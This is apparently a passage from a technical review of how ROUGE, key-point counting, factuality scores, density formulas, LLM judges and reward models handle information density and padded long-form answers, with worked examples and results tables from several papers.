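Padding in the reference is another problem. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o expand reference answers for CALF too. One exam question asks what attracted a company to build corn oil plants in four cities. The key information (plenty of corn, cheap land and cheap labour) takes 25 words. The expanded reference is 91 words long, starts with "Let's discuss this issue together" and ends by repeating that the region suits this kind of industry.

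Suppose one answer consists of the original 25 words. Another copies only the reference's two opening sentences and its closing sentence, which give no reason at all. Counting hyphenated words as one, ROUGE-1 scores them as follows:

| Answer | Words | Shared words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key points only | 25 | 24 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Opening and closing remarks only | 30 | 30 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

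All three versions of ROUGE-1 score the answer with no key points higher. No real student would write that answer, but the example shows that a metric can penalise long answers and still fail to identify dense ones. A vector-based metric such as BERTScore would have the same problem, because the second answer copies the reference's wording exactly.

### Counting the points directly

A more direct approach is to count the information. An evaluator lists the key points that a good answer needs, splits the answer into separate claims, and decides which claims match which key points. If the answer has $c$ words and $n$ claims, and $u$ of the $K$ key points appear in it correctly, then

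$$\text{recall} = \frac{u}{K}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{u}{n}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{100\,u}{c}.$$

Recall is the same as coverage. This form of precision assumes that each matching claim gives one key point and that repeated claims count as extra ones.

*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) uses a version of this approach for long answers to questions about images. GPT-4.1 gives each fact from a human answer a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how fully the generated answer covers it, and the average is the answer's completeness. It then scores each sentence of the generated answer for relevance in the same way. Annotators first had to remove about one in seven facts from the human answers because they were irrelevant, so a list of key points extracted automatically from a reference can contain padding.

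Relevance in MAVIS doesn't account for repetition. An answer that makes one relevant point in three different sentences can get full marks for all three. Counting distinct key points per word would give the second and third sentences no credit.

Other methods count claims to check their accuracy. FActScore, introduced in 2023, splits a text into "atomic" facts and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. It measures factual precision, so true but irrelevant facts don't lower the score. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. It also rewards the number of supported claims, $s$, up to a target, $T$. Its score is the F1 of precision and recall, where recall is $\min(s/T, 1)$.

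Suppose that the terse answer consists of four claims, all key points, and the padded answer has the same four plus three true statements that the question didn't call for. With a target of five claims for VeriScore, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Terse | Padded | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.80 | 0.80 | Tie |
| Share of claims that are true (as in FActScore) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
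| F1 with a target of five claims (as in VeriScore) | 0.89 | 1.00 | Padded |
| Share of claims that match a key point | 1.00 | 0.57 | Terse |
| Key points per 100 words | 16.7 | 6.7 | Terse |

Neither factuality method registers information density, though both work as their developers intended. VeriScore even ranks the padded answer higher, because its three irrelevant claims count toward the target number.

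Key-point scoring at TREC is closer to measuring coverage than information density. Assessors or language models label each point as essential or acceptable, then decide whether an answer supports it fully, partly or not at all. The word limit restricts how much a system can raise its coverage by writing more, but a 200-word answer scores no higher than a 400-word answer with the same points.

All of these counts depend on how finely the evaluator splits the text. "Neutrophils are granular cells and make up 50–70% of white blood cells" could count as one claim or two, and counting it as two doubles the apparent density. Two densities are comparable only if they use the same list of points and the same splitting rules.

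Splitting an answer into points doesn't guarantee a better judgment either. Fan and colleagues tested FineSurE, a summary evaluation method that extracts key facts from a reference and checks which of them a text contains. It averaged 45.4% on LFQA-E, below the 47.7% for always choosing the longer answer. G-Eval, which used GPT-4o to follow written evaluation steps without matching individual facts, averaged 61.6%.

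Small matching errors may explain part of this. Suppose one answer contains four of five key points and another contains three, and an evaluator is right 90% of the time about whether an answer contains a given point. If its errors are independent, it counts more points in the better answer only 66% of the time, finds a tie 26% of the time, and ranks the worse answer first 8% of the time. Annotators rarely called ties on LFQA-E, so nearly all of the evaluator's ties would be errors. People get much better results from a similar procedure, which suggests that the weak step is automatic matching rather than counting points.

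### Recent density formulas

Several newer papers measure density or wordiness explicitly, though they define these differently and mostly apply them to other kinds of text. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, had 13 models write detailed descriptions of images. A language model then read only the description and answered multiple-choice questions about the image, 74 on average, with the option of saying that it couldn't tell. If it answers $C$ of $M$ questions correctly from a description of $T$ tokens,

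$$\text{density} = 1000 \times \frac{C/M}{T}.$$

Because the questions are fixed in advance, irrelevant text earns nothing and repeated text earns nothing extra. But the formula favours brevity so strongly that it nearly reverses the ranking by accuracy. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Tokens per description | Mean density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34 | 173 | 2.55 |
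| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 222 | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54 | 349 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 561 | 1.34 |

GPT-4o has the highest mean density and the lowest accuracy of the 13 models. The rank correlation between accuracy and mean density across the models is −0.74. If the researchers pool all the images instead of averaging the densities of individual images, GPT-5.5 has the highest density, at 2.08 compared with 1.91 for GPT-4o.

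Extra text can add information even when it lowers density. Gemini's descriptions have 339 more tokens than GPT-5.5's and answer another 21% of the questions, so the extra text has a density of about 0.6, well below GPT-5.5's overall density but still far from zero. Writers usually give the most obvious facts first, so density tends to fall as an answer becomes more complete. An evaluator that maximised density alone would rank an answer with one key point in four words above the terse answer, which has four key points in 24 words. Density is more useful for choosing between answers with similar coverage.

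*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the density of a short explanation as its ROUGE precision multiplied by a penalty for exceeding the reference's length. ROUGE precision counts matching words, so correct paraphrases lower the score. The penalty, as described, doesn't discourage very short explanations, so a single word from the reference could score highly. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step, the density of its explanations fell from 0.540 to 0.246, while their semantic accuracy fell only from 0.493 to 0.455. The drop in density was most likely due to length or wording rather than meaning.

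*ConCISE* (2025) measures redundancy without a reference answer. It has language models summarise an answer and remove words from it, and treats what they can remove as redundant. This could identify filler in long answers, where references are expensive. However, a short, tightly written answer to the wrong question has little to remove, so the method needs a separate check of relevance.

A simpler approach is to measure excess length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) sets a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt and counts the extra characters:

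$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ L - B),$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $B$ is the length of the minimal answer. If the minimal answer to the earlier question has 20 words, the terse answer has an excess of 4 words and the padded one an excess of 40. An answer shorter than the minimum has no excess, even if it omits every key point. The method suits its intended prompts, for which a brief answer is ideal, but an open-ended question may have no single minimal answer.

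Information theory defines density very differently. *The Density of Thought* (2026) measures the density of a step in a model's reasoning by the average surprise of its tokens. This is the logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a density of about 3.0. Researchers who treat low perplexity as a sign of quality therefore prefer text with less information in this sense. Neither low nor high perplexity indicates the density a reader wants, because a wrong percentage can be more surprising than the right one, and random words are more surprising still.

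*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) uses a measure closer to a count of key points. A prompted model identifies the distinct reasoning steps in a text, and the paper reports their number per 1,000 words. Simply repeating a step doesn't raise the count, but the measure doesn't show whether the steps are correct or necessary.

### Tests with padded answers

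The clearest test of whether an evaluator registers density is to change an answer's length without changing its content. An evaluator that rewards density should nearly always choose the shorter version. One that rewards only coverage should call a tie or choose each version about equally often, and one with a length bias should choose the longer version.

The padding instructions determine what such a test measures. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for relevant but redundant sentences and prohibits new information, while *One Bias After Another* (2026) asks for more explanation, more detailed steps and additional context. Some readers would find those additions useful, so an evaluator that prefers the longer version isn't necessarily wrong.

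How traditional metrics handle information density is largely predictable from their formulas. ROUGE's F1 would do very well on a padding test, but only because it penalises words that don't match the reference, whether or not they are useful.

Prompted judges do worse on padded answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both scored close to zero on the bias scale, where an evaluator that always chose the shorter of two equivalent answers would score −1. This is weak support for Soumik's conclusion that they penalise filler. Both judges also preferred complete answers to cut-off ones, but that doesn't show that they are sensitive to density, because cutting an answer short removes points as well as words. They behaved much like evaluators of coverage.

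Norman and colleagues found very little length bias in any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench. The highest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges were below 0.005. They caution against generalising, because the test used one rubric and one way of measuring differences in length. It also used ordinary answers, which differ in content as well as length, so a low value doesn't show how a judge responds to pure padding. In *PRIMEAPE*, however, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers more than people did.

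Pairs that people rate as ties provide a more natural test, since neither answer should have a large advantage in content. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined tied pairs of spoken answers whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens, and every model tested preferred the longer answer. The ranking of systems still correlated above 0.9 with the human one, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favour particular systems. A judge can therefore rank systems much as people do while consistently preferring longer answers that people consider no better.

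Extra information can also distract judges from errors. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. If the two accuracies were 66% and 53%, for example, a judge would be right on about 89% of pairs where the more informative answer was correct and 17% where it was wrong. Such a judge registers the amount of information but fails to check whether it is correct, which a useful measure of density has to do.

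For trained judges, the best evidence comes from five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. The researchers tested how often each model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on grade-school maths problems, with the correct solution in either a concise or a verbose form:

| Reward model | Correct solution concise (%) | Correct solution verbose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
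| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of model, did far better when the correct solution was verbose. The other four models did better when it was concise, as one would expect from a judge that rewards density. Correcting for length raised AllenAI-Llama's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and hardly changed its accuracy on concise ones. The same correction lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions to 46.6%, so its earlier accuracy on them had depended heavily on length.

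The preference for concise solutions may not carry over to open-ended explanations. A maths solution needs few words once its steps are complete, and a longer rewrite gives the model more places to flag a possible error. On general instructions, the reward models in Hu and colleagues' study scored detailed answers higher, though these also contained more information. A reward model could produce both results if it rewarded extra content and penalised filler, or if it had simply learned to give high scores to short maths solutions and long explanations.
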